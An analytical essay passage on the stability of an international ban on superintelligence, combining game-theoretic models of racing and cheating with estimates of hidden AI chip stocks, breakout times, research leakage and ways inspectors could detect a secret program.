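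- **Safety level (s)**: the chance that the winner avoids catastrophe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

The 15% risk from racing is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 of them, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when they are level. Racing against a rival that pauses brings a boost of B = (1 − s)/σ and raises the racer's chance to P / (P + (1 − P)e^(−B)). With σ at 0.1, cutting corners lifts a level state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Its expected payoff is

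chance of winning × [own s − (1 − own s)C] + chance of losing × [rival's s × (1 − W) − (1 − rival's s)C]

The winner's safety level decides whether catastrophe follows, and a catastrophe costs both states C. For two level states with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 3, the formula gives these payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.500 | −0.185 |
| **State races** | 0.327 | −0.025 |

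This is an assurance game. Pausing is better by 0.173 if the rival pauses, and racing is better by 0.160 if it races. At a lower C, racing against a pausing rival becomes the better choice, and at a high enough C, pausing is better even against a rival that races. The two boundaries for the frontrunner are

lower: C = W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

upper: C = sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

The laggard's boundaries have P in place of 1 − P. For level states, the two sets are the same:

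| Assumptions | Lower boundary | Upper boundary |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

Below the lower boundary, in the world Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both states race. Between the boundaries, in Trust, two outcomes are stable, one where both race and one where both pause. Above the upper boundary, in Safe Harmony, each state pauses whatever the other does.

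Both boundaries fall when uncertainty is greater, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chance of winning. With σ at 0.2, a state level with its rival raises its chance of winning only to 68% by racing while the rival pauses. The boundaries also fall when the winner doesn't take everything, because the loser then has less to fear.

Their fourth world, Subversion, appears only when one state is well ahead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice (Δ = 0.2, σ = 0.1, W = 1). Racing while the frontrunner pauses raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. For any C between about 1.35 and 3.56, the frontrunner does best to pause even if it knows the laggard will race, and the laggard does best to race even if it knows the frontrunner will pause. The two states can therefore agree completely about the danger and still differ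 in how sure they must be of the other's compliance before pausing.

### How much doubt is too much

Roussel and colleagues do not calculate how sure a state must be that its rival complies, but the figure follows from their payoff formula. At C = 3, for example, the required confidence is 0.160 / (0.160 + 0.173), or 48%. The table repeats this calculation for level states at other costs.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | W = 1, σ = 0.1 | W = 1, σ = 0.2 | W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 |
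|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No confidence is enough | 70% | 85% |
| 1.6 | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| 2 | 79% | 6% | 42% |
| 3 | 48% | None needed | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | None needed | 5% |

In the first column, a state certain that its rival complies would still race if C were below 1.59, so doubt makes no difference there. Between 1.59 and 8.86, a small doubt changes the decision only near the lower boundary. A 1% doubt does so only if C is below about 1.61, and a 10% doubt only if C is below about 1.77.

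A government's choice therefore depends much more on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be than on whether it is 95% or 99% sure that its rival complies. When W = 1, a mutual pause is worth one half to a level state. Defeat is worse than that pause by one half, and catastrophe is worse by C plus one half. Measured this way, catastrophe is about four times as bad as defeat at the lower boundary, and 11 times as bad at C = 5, where 20% confidence is enough.

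No one has measured C for any government. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then founded. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and Trump's wish in September 2026 to leave AI exactly where it is suggests the opposite. A poll showing that people are worried also doesn't show whether they consider catastrophe twice as bad as defeat or ten times as bad.

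A government that thinks the two disasters equally bad has a C of zero, so racing is its best choice in the model. This result comes mostly from the model's odd assumption that somebody wins the race even when both states pause. If two level states both honor the pause, each still has a 50% chance of ending up under the other's domination. A ban that both sides kept would remove that danger. The result is therefore a less serious problem than it looks for Katzke and Futerman, who expect survival-minded states to rank the two disasters equally and still prefer restraint.

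The model is also a poor fit for secret cheating because it leaves out concealment and detection, and each state moves only once, so neither can respond to what the other did. It also ties speed to danger, so a racer that accepts more risk automatically goes faster. If racing carries a 30% risk instead of 15%, the lower boundary falls to 0.58 but the upper one rises to about 21. Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications, including the limit of two players, and expect that adding more states would leave less room for a moratorium.

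### A ban under which nobody builds

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, uses a simpler model that is closer to a real ban. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens. If one side builds it, that side either wins or loses control, and loss of control is a disaster for both. If both build it, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the first system determines the outcome.

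The essay replies to Leopold Aschenbrenner and to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments who states the cheating objection unusually clearly. Ash argues that mutual deterrence works for nuclear weapons because a country can build them without using them, whereas building AGI is the same act as using it. If a rival secretly builds AGI and keeps control of it, the victim has nothing left to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

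To test this, let a win be worth 1, let loss of control be d times as bad as winning is good, and let r be its probability. A state that builds while its rival complies expects (1 − r) − rd, and a ban that both keep is worth 0. So cheating on a faithful rival is a mistake whenever

r > 1 / (1 + d)

Ash's 50% threshold is correct only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Grace (2026) makes a similar point in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, arguing that going fast is not clearly good for the state that does it, even if that state considers only its own interests.

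The value of defeat does not appear in this condition, so the essay is right that dread of losing can never turn the race from an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. But this helps a frightened government less than it seems, because dread of losing still raises how confident the government must be that its rival complies. Defeat does not affect G, because a state cannot lose to a rival that complies, but it does affect L. If defeat is as bad as winning is good, the required confidence in this model is (1 − r)/(rd). With a 20% risk of losing control and doom nine times as bad as winning is good, that is 44%. If defeat is as bad as doom, it rises to 80%. If defeat is 11 times as bad as doom, it rises to 98%, and a 3% doubt about the rival's compliance is enough to justify building.

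So the objection can succeed even in an assurance game, if the state's dread of foreign rule is extreme. L also depends on what the winner would do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that has gained a decisive strategic advantage and privately knows whether it would use that advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. If the state could convince its rival beforehand that it would not, the rival would have less to fear from complying and would need less confidence that the state was complying too.

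One commenter on the essay objected that the value of winning might equal or exceed the harm of doom, since a winner could use the resources of the universe for its own ends. The commenter also pointed out that a superintelligence might let an individual leader live almost forever. Either consideration lowers d, and at a d of one half, the risk of losing control would have to exceed 67% before restraint made sense. On the other hand, the essay's model ignores any danger from the side that finishes second. If that side could also lose control of its system and cause a disaster, a second program would add to the danger, and pausing could be the better choice even if the rival builds.

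### RAND's models

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more conditional answer than the title of their paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests. In their model, two countries each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating, which means putting less effort into reducing risk. The first to develop AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x, less than one half, of developing AGI first.

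The reward for accelerating alone is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If it exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as an assurance game. With their payoffs, the required confidence is the reward for accelerating alone divided by c.

Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and x is 25%. The reward for accelerating alone is 0.25 × 8 = 2. With a shared cost of 1, a state would accelerate even if it were certain that its rival was complying. With a cost of 2.5, it must be 80% confident of its rival's compliance to comply itself, and with a cost of 20, 10% confident. As with Roussel and colleagues, a small doubt is enough to make the state accelerate only when the cost barely exceeds the reward.

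In this model, one of the two countries always develops AGI, whatever they choose, and the baseline is just a more careful way of developing it. The model therefore doesn't represent a ban any more than theirs does. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, though they acknowledge that differing perceptions would change the strategies. That is a large concession, since much of the fear about a rival is that it does not see the danger.

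In the repeated version of the model, the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives. Cooperation can then last if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other has done so. The example with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1 is a prisoner's dilemma when the countries choose only once. When they choose repeatedly, and ordinary returns on AI investment are the same at either pace, mutual restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 50%. A cheater benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives before the other side responds, but the dangerous race it started continues after the response. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain when AGI is far away than when it is close.

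The threat of punishment works only if the other country notices the cheating after one round. Abraham and colleagues say that punishment requires some way of detecting that a rival is not cooperating. If a program stays hidden for five rounds, the cheating country keeps its head start for all five.

Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND. In the basic game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but the stable outcome is that each sabotages the other. "Wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike worsen the prospects for cooperation. So does repeated play, which can help in Abraham and colleagues' model. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding existential and systemic risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment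 and proliferation. In both models, whether restraint is stable depends mainly on how much of the danger from building falls on the builder.

### Exceeding an agreed cap

Some critics think it is misleading to frame the choice as building or not building. They argue that states would have to agree on a cap on AI capability, and that each could then gain some power by slightly exceeding it. If both governments came to see AI as more dangerous, they would agree on a lower cap, but each would still have a reason to exceed it.

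A small example shows that the logic is sound. Suppose each level of capability above today's adds 4 to the payoff of the state that reaches it and takes 2 from its rival's. The danger, which is subtracted from each state's payoff, is half the sum of the squares of the two states' levels. The best common cap is level 1, but a state whose rival stays at level 1 does best by going to level 4, which improves its payoff by 4.5. If the danger doubles, the best cap falls to 0.5 and the cheater's best level falls to 2. Cheating still improves the state's payoff, but by half as much, 2.25.

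The same example shows why fear of AI matters after all. If superintelligence begins at level 3, a cheater in the first case builds it, while a cheater in the second case stops well short. The rejoinder shows only that states would be tempted to cheat slightly on an agreement, not that they would be tempted to run a hidden program all the way to superintelligence.

It also assumes that danger rises smoothly. If danger jumps at some known point, the parties can set the cap just below that point, so that even a small breach carries a large risk. But nobody knows where such a point would be, and a government that thinks the danger lies well above the cap will think it can cheat safely. Some governments keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them, but a state that is already worried about a secret program will not want to rely on that.

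### When a cheater can be caught

The calculations so far have left out the chance of catching a hidden program, except for the repeated game, in which the rival always notices. Including that chance changes the answer a great deal.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements enforced by tamper-resistant devices on AI chips. Once one side detects cheating, both race openly, so the cheater's advantage is whatever head start it built up before that. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning the race is worth U, and losing is worth 0, cheating on a faithful rival is a mistake when

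U × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (cheater's chance of winning) < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's example, U is 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, so a cheater would need a better than 74% chance of winning. They think quick detection would make such odds very unlikely. If U is 2, however, a 56% chance is enough to make cheating worthwhile. They also state that cheating is never worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe is above 1/U, or 67% when U is 1.5. Their inequality actually implies a threshold of 1 − 1/U, or 33%, so this mistake understates their case.

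The 74% figure assumes that the rival is certain to comply. A state with doubts needs a wider margin. If two states that cheat at the same time have even odds of winning, a state that would have a 60% chance of winning by cheating alone must be about 42% sure that its rival complies. If that chance is 70%, it must be about 83% sure. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic, and that correcting this could make cheating somewhat more tempting.

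*Detection in a prisoner's dilemma.* The economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between two states. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each state, and an open race is worth 1.0 to each. A successful secret breakout is worth 3.2 to the state that breaks out and 0.6 to the state that waits. These payoffs are based on chosen values for survival and control, and on catastrophe risks of 10% if neither state advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. If a state discovers its rival's program in time, it restarts its own, and both get the open-race payoff of 1.0.

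A cheater whose chance of discovery is p therefore expects a payoff of 3.2 − 2.2p. When p is about 32%, this equals the 2.5 from complying, so a one-in-three chance of timely discovery is enough to deter a state that trusts its rival. Gan distinguishes deterring a program from stopping it. At that detection rate, a state that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time.

Detection also protects the state that complies, because it can restart instead of waiting to lose. Putting both effects into Gan's payoffs gives a required confidence for each chance of discovery:

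| Chance of timely discovery | Required confidence |
|---|---|
| Below 32% | No confidence is enough |
| 35% | 79% |
| 40% | 57% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 90% | 3% |

With Gan's payoffs, inspection turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and the confidence a state needs in its rival's compliance then drops quickly. If the odds of catching a cheater in time are even, a state should comply when it thinks its rival is at least 33% likely to comply. The payoffs are illustrative, so the exact percentages mean little, but mediocre inspection is enough in this model, contrary to the objection that it must be nearly perfect. Mutual racing also remains a stable outcome, so two states that expect each other to cheat can still end up racing.

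The longer a pause lasts, the harder it becomes to catch a cheater in time. Inspectors must find the cheater before it catches up with or overtakes its rival, and it can do so faster as computing power grows during the pause. In Gan's main example, a follower that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch the leader, but one that starts two years in needs less than six. Inspections with a 32% chance of finding the first program in time would have only about a 17% chance of finding the second. The parties can inspect more intensively, but each will accept monitoring costs only up to what it gains from cooperating. Under Gan's cost assumptions, they reach that limit after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months.

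The threat to restart must also be credible. It is credible in Gan's main example, because an open race (1.0) is better than waiting to lose (0.6). But in the broader scenario from which Gan takes the growth of AI, an open race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level, the leading state would rather let the rival finish than race it. The rival knows this, so it has nothing to fear from being caught, and no amount of inspection deters it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause have made a race more survivable.

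More danger therefore makes a ban easier to keep if a lone hidden program is likely to destroy its builder, because cheating then has little appeal. But if most of the danger comes from two states racing at once, more danger makes the ban harder to keep, because a lone cheater is fairly safe and its victim is too frightened of a race to respond. In that situation L and G are both negative, and the surer a state is that its rival will comply, the more it gains by cheating.

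## How far a hidden program could get

Inspectors have to find a hidden program before it reaches superintelligence, so how fast they must be depends on how long the program needs to get there, which is called its breakout time. An inspectorate that takes five years to find a secret laboratory would be too slow to stop a program that needs one year, but probably fast enough to stop one that needs fifteen.

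A hidden program needs chips, and it can count only on those it concealed before the ban or can obtain secretly afterwards. Its training methods and data determine how much capability it gets from each chip. It also needs researchers, some of whom may now be AI systems. It can save years of work if research that the ban still permits is leaked or published.

The most detailed public estimates of how far a hidden program could get accompany *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters. Its recommended plan, Plan A, is looser than most proposed bans. Under Plan A, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both can audit. They gradually raise a shared limit on AI capability, stop at about the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and allow superintelligence only in 2040. Without a deal, superintelligence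 arrives around 2030 in the scenario. A strict ban would leave less permitted research for a hidden program to copy, but it would probably have to last longer.

The forecasters have published less about a hidden program's staff than about its chips. In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of them argued that a hidden program would struggle to use the expert-level AI systems that Plan A makes legal, because monitors would see the tasks it gave them. It could run its own copies of older models instead, but those copies would take up chips it also needs for experiments and training. The deal's starting date therefore matters a great deal. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can take over the coding at AI companies. A co-author finds hidden programs much more worrying if the deal begins after that point, when a cheater would start with a capable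 AI workforce.

### Chips a state could hide

The forecasters and their colleagues have given several figures for the hidden stock, and these differ because they measure different things. The table gives them in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip.

| Figure | What it measures | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (median) | Share of the world's AI compute that China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence | About 1.5 million H100e |
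| 1.5% | Share of existing chips that trackers fail to locate | 3 million H100e, if the world has 200 million |
| 500,000 against 200 million | Assumption in the scenario's branch about a Chinese hidden program | 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% |
| 30 times less | Hidden program compared with a leading laboratory before the deal | Not stated |

The 0.5% estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both China and the United States act competently. The forecasters' 80% range runs from 0.1% to 1.4%. They think an American program could hide about as much, though they have studied that case less closely.

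The 1.5% comes from *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario. It is the share of existing chips left if trackers find 98.5% of them, mainly because sales are recorded and large data centers are hard to hide. The essay assumes that one government has hidden all the chips the trackers missed. This worst-case figure is just above the top of the forecasters' range, as expected, so it does not contradict the median.

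The branch about Chinese cheating assumes fewer hidden chips than the median estimate. It gives the hidden program 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million. The median is 1.5 million chips, or 0.5% of the total, which implies a world stock of about 300 million. That fits a deal that takes full effect about a year later, while the stock is still growing. A cautious government should plan for at least 3 million hidden chips, six times as many as in the branch.

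### Chips already smuggled

These are forecasts about 2029 and 2030, but smuggling provides some evidence of how many chips can disappear today. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China illegally through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median is about 3% of the world's stock at the time and a third of China's.

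Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reached this range using two methods. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100e. About half of that comes from a single case, in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The researchers then allowed for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and got a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of gray-market vendors inside China by the volume each one sells, and gives 700,000.

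The two medians agree, which is reassuring, but both ranges are wide. The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is discovered, which the researchers put at 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%. They based that figure partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured it for chips.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, confirms that the trade has continued, but its evidence gives little indication of the scale. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Those shipments are worth about 0.5% of the alleged Supermicro diversion. C4ADS thinks its findings are almost certainly an undercount because it tallied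 only chips explicitly mentioned in the available documents.

The 500,000 hidden chips in the scenario's branch are plausible, since smugglers had probably moved more than that by the end of 2025. The top of Epoch AI's range already exceeds the forecasters' median of 1.5 million. But smuggled chips are quickly becoming a smaller share of the world's total. If that total reached 200 million, 660,000 smuggled chips would be only 0.33% of it.

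Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so vendors can advertise smuggled ones openly, and the buyers include ordinary companies and universities. A secret program would have to collect these chips or start a separate supply, then hide them from inspectors, who currently have no access to China. But it would not need smugglers for chips made in China. Epoch AI's estimate excludes those chips and the computing power that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centers.

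### What permitted research gives away

A program short of chips can make up for it with better algorithms, and it need not invent them itself. Plan A deliberately lets AI research continue, so its authors had to ask how much of the results a hidden program could use. One of them compared three rules:

- **Total research transparency.** Companies publish all their training code and algorithms, but keep secret their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) and some of their data.
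- **Filtered transparency.** A select group of auditors and researchers sees the code in long-term isolation and passes on safety information that both governments have agreed to release.
- **Algorithmic security.** The auditors are isolated too, but can send out almost nothing beyond an occasional yes or no.

| Rule | Algorithms and data that leak | Model weights that leak | Total progress a hidden program can use | Safety information the public gets |
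|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The totals assume that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from larger training runs, whose results are in the weights. Under total transparency, the total is half of 67% plus half of 10%, or about 38%. The original table labels the 67%, 47% and 14% as the shares defended, but its totals are correct only if these are the shares that leak. All the inputs are personal judgments, so the ranking of the rules is more reliable than the percentages.

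The author prefers total transparency, even though it gives a hidden program more than five times as much as the strictest rule does, because it lets outsiders check whether the legal AI systems are safe and stops any company from keeping a breakthrough to itself. Plan A tries to limit the leak by getting most of its progress from additional chips, since a hidden program can copy a published algorithm but not a guarded data center. If only a quarter of progress came from algorithms and data, total transparency would leak about 24%, the same as filtered transparency in the table. The drawback of relying on chips is that there would be many more of them if the deal collapsed and both sides went back to racing.

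If a ban stopped all frontier research, there would be far less to leak. But a hidden program would still start with whatever was public when the ban took effect, plus anything its spies had already stolen.

### From chips to years

The gap between 500,000 H100e and 200 million is 400-fold. Suppose that better algorithms are the program's only way to close it. Each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, half as many chips can do the same work, and 400 is about 8.6 doublings (2 × 2 × 2 and so on, 8.6 times). If efficiency triples every year, which is about 1.6 doublings, the program closes the gap in

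ln 400 / ln 3 ≈ 5.5 years

At that point its hidden chips can do what the whole world's chips could do when the deal began. The answer is much more sensitive to the yearly gain than to the number of chips:

| Compute gap | Efficiency triples each year | Doubles each year | Grows 1.6-fold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400-fold (all the world's chips) | 5.5 years | 8.6 years | 12.7 years |
| 200-fold (the half used for AI research and development) | 4.8 years | 7.6 years | 11.3 years |
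| 30-fold (one leading laboratory) | 3.1 years | 4.9 years | 7.2 years |

The 30-fold gap may be the most relevant, because no single laboratory ever had all the world's chips. If efficiency tripled every year, raising the hidden stock from 500,000 chips to 3 million would save the program only about 1.6 years.

*Introducing Plan A* reports a longer breakout time than most entries in this table. It says a hidden program would need "somewhere north of a decade" to set off an intelligence explosion, even with 1.5% of the world's chips. One reader of the scenario could not see why the program would need so long to do about a year's work. The deal takes full effect in 2030, about a year before an open race would have produced superintelligence, yet the reader took the branch about Chinese cheating to imply that the hidden program needs until about 2044.

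The forecasters answered that the program has very few chips. With 1/400 of the world's chips, it would need 400 years to do what the whole world could do in one year if algorithms never improved. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would need about 5.5 years and would do roughly two-thirds of the work in the last year. Inspectors who found the program after four years might see an unimpressive laboratory and wrongly conclude that it was no threat.

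The reader expected the program to match top human experts in 2043. If closing a 400-fold gap took from 2030 until then, efficiency would be growing only about 1.6-fold a year. Such slow growth is plausible for a small, isolated program, because researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which also need chips, and Plan A's regulators would be holding back algorithmic progress everywhere else. But the forecasters' long breakout time depends on that slowdown. If the program could somehow keep up a threefold yearly gain, the decade-long breakout time would fall by about half.

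Hidden chips also wear out. A critic of Plan A suggested in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use. If so, a program with no new supply could run only half its chips at a time if it had to last a decade. Its 400-fold gap would double to 800-fold, but closing the larger gap would take only about eight more months at a threefold yearly gain. Wear would matter much more for a program that needs fifteen years.

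The Plan A author who estimated the leaks put the risk that a hidden program overtakes the deal at about 20%, including cases in which the program is only on track to overtake and forces the other side to act. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the forecasters gave about a 10% chance that a program would match top human experts across cognitive tasks before 2040 without anyone detecting it. The estimates are compatible because the second covers a narrower event. A program can upset the deal without reaching that level or staying hidden.

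Both figures already allow for the chance of being found, and the 20% also allows for neither government trying to cheat. They are the closest available figures to p, the chance that a rival succeeds in secret if the state complies. The 20% happens to match Katzke and Futerman's example, in which a program that carried a 10% risk of its own had to cut the rival's chance nearly in half to be worthwhile. If p is only 10%, such a program cannot lower the total risk.

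The forecasters worry more about the deal breaking down or seriously degrading, which they think has about a 50% chance of happening in its first ten years. The author who gave the 20% figure considers a breakdown only slightly less harmful than a successful hidden program.

A stricter ban might make a small hidden program more dangerous. Under Plan A, everyone has expert-level AI by the mid-2030s, so 100,000 hidden chips would not give a cheater much advantage. One of its authors contrasted this with a world that had shut AI down and dismantled its chip factories. By 2040, a hidden program of that size might have improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 or 100 and be a few years from automating AI research, while nobody else had anything comparable. A critic replied that a superintelligence in such a world would have few robots or spare chips to use. It would have to build factories and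 drones before it could defeat anyone, and other states would probably notice and bomb them. That is a good reply unless the superintelligence can do enormous damage without much industry, for example with cyberattacks or a pathogen.

### A much cheaper method

All these estimates assume that AI keeps needing vast numbers of chips. If someone found a method 1,000 times more efficient, work that now takes 100 million H100e would take 100,000, and a hidden program with 500,000 H100e would have five times what it needed. If the method were 100,000 times more efficient, the work would take only 1,000 H100e, and finding 98.5% of the world's chips would do almost nothing to prevent it.

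The human brain is evidence that such a method is possible. By one common estimate, it performs about a thousand trillion operations a second, roughly what a single H100 can do. If that is right, the 500,000 chips in the scenario could run at least several hundred thousand minds of human ability, provided someone knew how to program them. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects researchers to reach advanced AI through small experiments and published papers. He thinks that once a new approach is known, tens of thousands of actors will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch.

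The forecasters reply that sudden improvements that work with far less computing power than the leading laboratories use have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. Another defender of Plan A estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress helps only at large scale, so a small program could not use it.

A low historical rate is weaker evidence if research is speeding up. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up likely comes from AI helping with the research. If algorithmic efficiency improved twice as fast as assumed, it would rise ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the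 400-fold gap would close in about 2.7 years.

That calculation overstates how far a hidden program could get, because METR measured a company with an enormous number of chips, and its finding covers gains from larger training runs as well as from better algorithms. A small program would have to divide its few chips between AI researchers and their experiments. But if a legal laboratory, with thousands of AI researchers and plenty of chips, finds a more efficient method first, the hidden program only has to read about it. *AI 2040* concedes that under total transparency a new approach would go straight to any hidden programs, and nobody could take it back.

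### Restricting the research

The best reply to this danger is for a ban to limit research as well as chips. People who accept this disagree about what to restrict. One critic of Plan A wants penalties for sharing advances in machine learning, citing long-standing US controls on knowledge about military radar and nuclear weapons. Under this proposal, only researchers with security clearances would work on advanced AI, with Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones.

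Secrecy of this kind could keep a cheap method from thousands of companies and small states, but not from the two governments best able to run a hidden program, because each would have people in the other's laboratories. In the discussion on the AI Futures Project's scenario, another participant asked how the deal could survive once both governments had such a method and either could run it in secret. The critic answered that secrecy would mainly gain time, and that human extinction would probably follow within three years anyway. A ban can keep a cheap method from a rival government only by stopping researchers from looking for it.

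A Plan A co-author conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation, not from transparency alone. A skeptic in the same discussion doubted that regulators could slow progress by more than a factor of two. The skeptic expected that they would be understaffed, would argue about other features of AI, and might recognize a risky advance only after several companies had copied it.

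Even that modest slowdown would be valuable. At half the pace, a threefold yearly gain would become a gain of about 1.7-fold, and closing a 400-fold gap would take almost 11 years instead of 5.5. The slowdown would do much less against a single large breakthrough, which could come from a few people working on ordinary computers that inspectors don't count.

Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects, and a ban can also stop the design of better ones. *Introducing Plan A* warns that if chips and algorithms both keep improving, the kind of hardware found in universities may eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI. Governments that do not trust each other would then be unable to make a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. According to the essay, some cheap measures could delay this, but preventing it entirely might require authoritarian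 methods or slower economic growth.

Limits on research also slow progress on safety. *AI 2040* says it is probably impossible to learn how to control advanced AI without improving algorithms along the way. A ban on all such research lengthens the breakout time, but it also delays the knowledge that would let governments lift the ban safely, and a hidden program can use the extra years.

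## How likely a hidden program is to be found

A secret program with more chips can finish sooner but is harder to hide. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). At that rate, the 500,000 hidden chips in the AI Futures Project's scenario would draw about 650 MW, roughly two-thirds of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer, more efficient chips might draw half as much. Eight chips, by contrast, fit in one server and use about as much power as four electric ovens.

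### What each source of evidence can show

*Sales records.* MIRI's draft agreement (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*) relies heavily on several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors. Such records can account for most chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving about a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

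Records of ownership don't show where a chip is or what it is doing. The same researchers had located buildings housing only 15% of the chips, though they looked only for large facilities. Smuggled chips also drop out of the records, and CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smuggling has probably been large enough to seriously undermine American export controls. Suppliers of other equipment offer a partial check, because a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips (Baker and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025).

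Large data centers are conspicuous in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how it catalogs them by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and uses a series of images to work out when construction began and ended. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. In the one open test they cite, an image classifier found every facility above that size and missed all four below it. A data center with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment that resembles a hospital's or hotel's. Images also show little of what is underground, and Scher and Thiergart warn that some methods of finding underground construction can't tell a data center from other underground construction.

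*Power and cooling.* AI chips draw a lot of power day and night, unlike most buildings around them. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that even 16 H100s with their cooling would use about as much electricity as 20 American households. Utilities have found loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at some 4,000 sites, each drawing roughly as much as 16 chips would. The utility cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing readings across its network. But a heavy, steady load does not prove that a site is running AI, since smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have one too.

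Parshall's method also assumes that investigators can trust the meter readings. That is reasonable when Washington is looking for a rogue company in Ohio, but much less so when it is looking for a Chinese state program, because the Chinese state owns the meters.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and follow payments for chips, buildings and staff. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that violating MIRI's draft by training a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, would cost about $441 million. That is a lot for a company to hide, but a very small amount compared with a great power's defense budget. Public estimates of what interception can achieve are nearly useless because the agencies keep their abilities secret.

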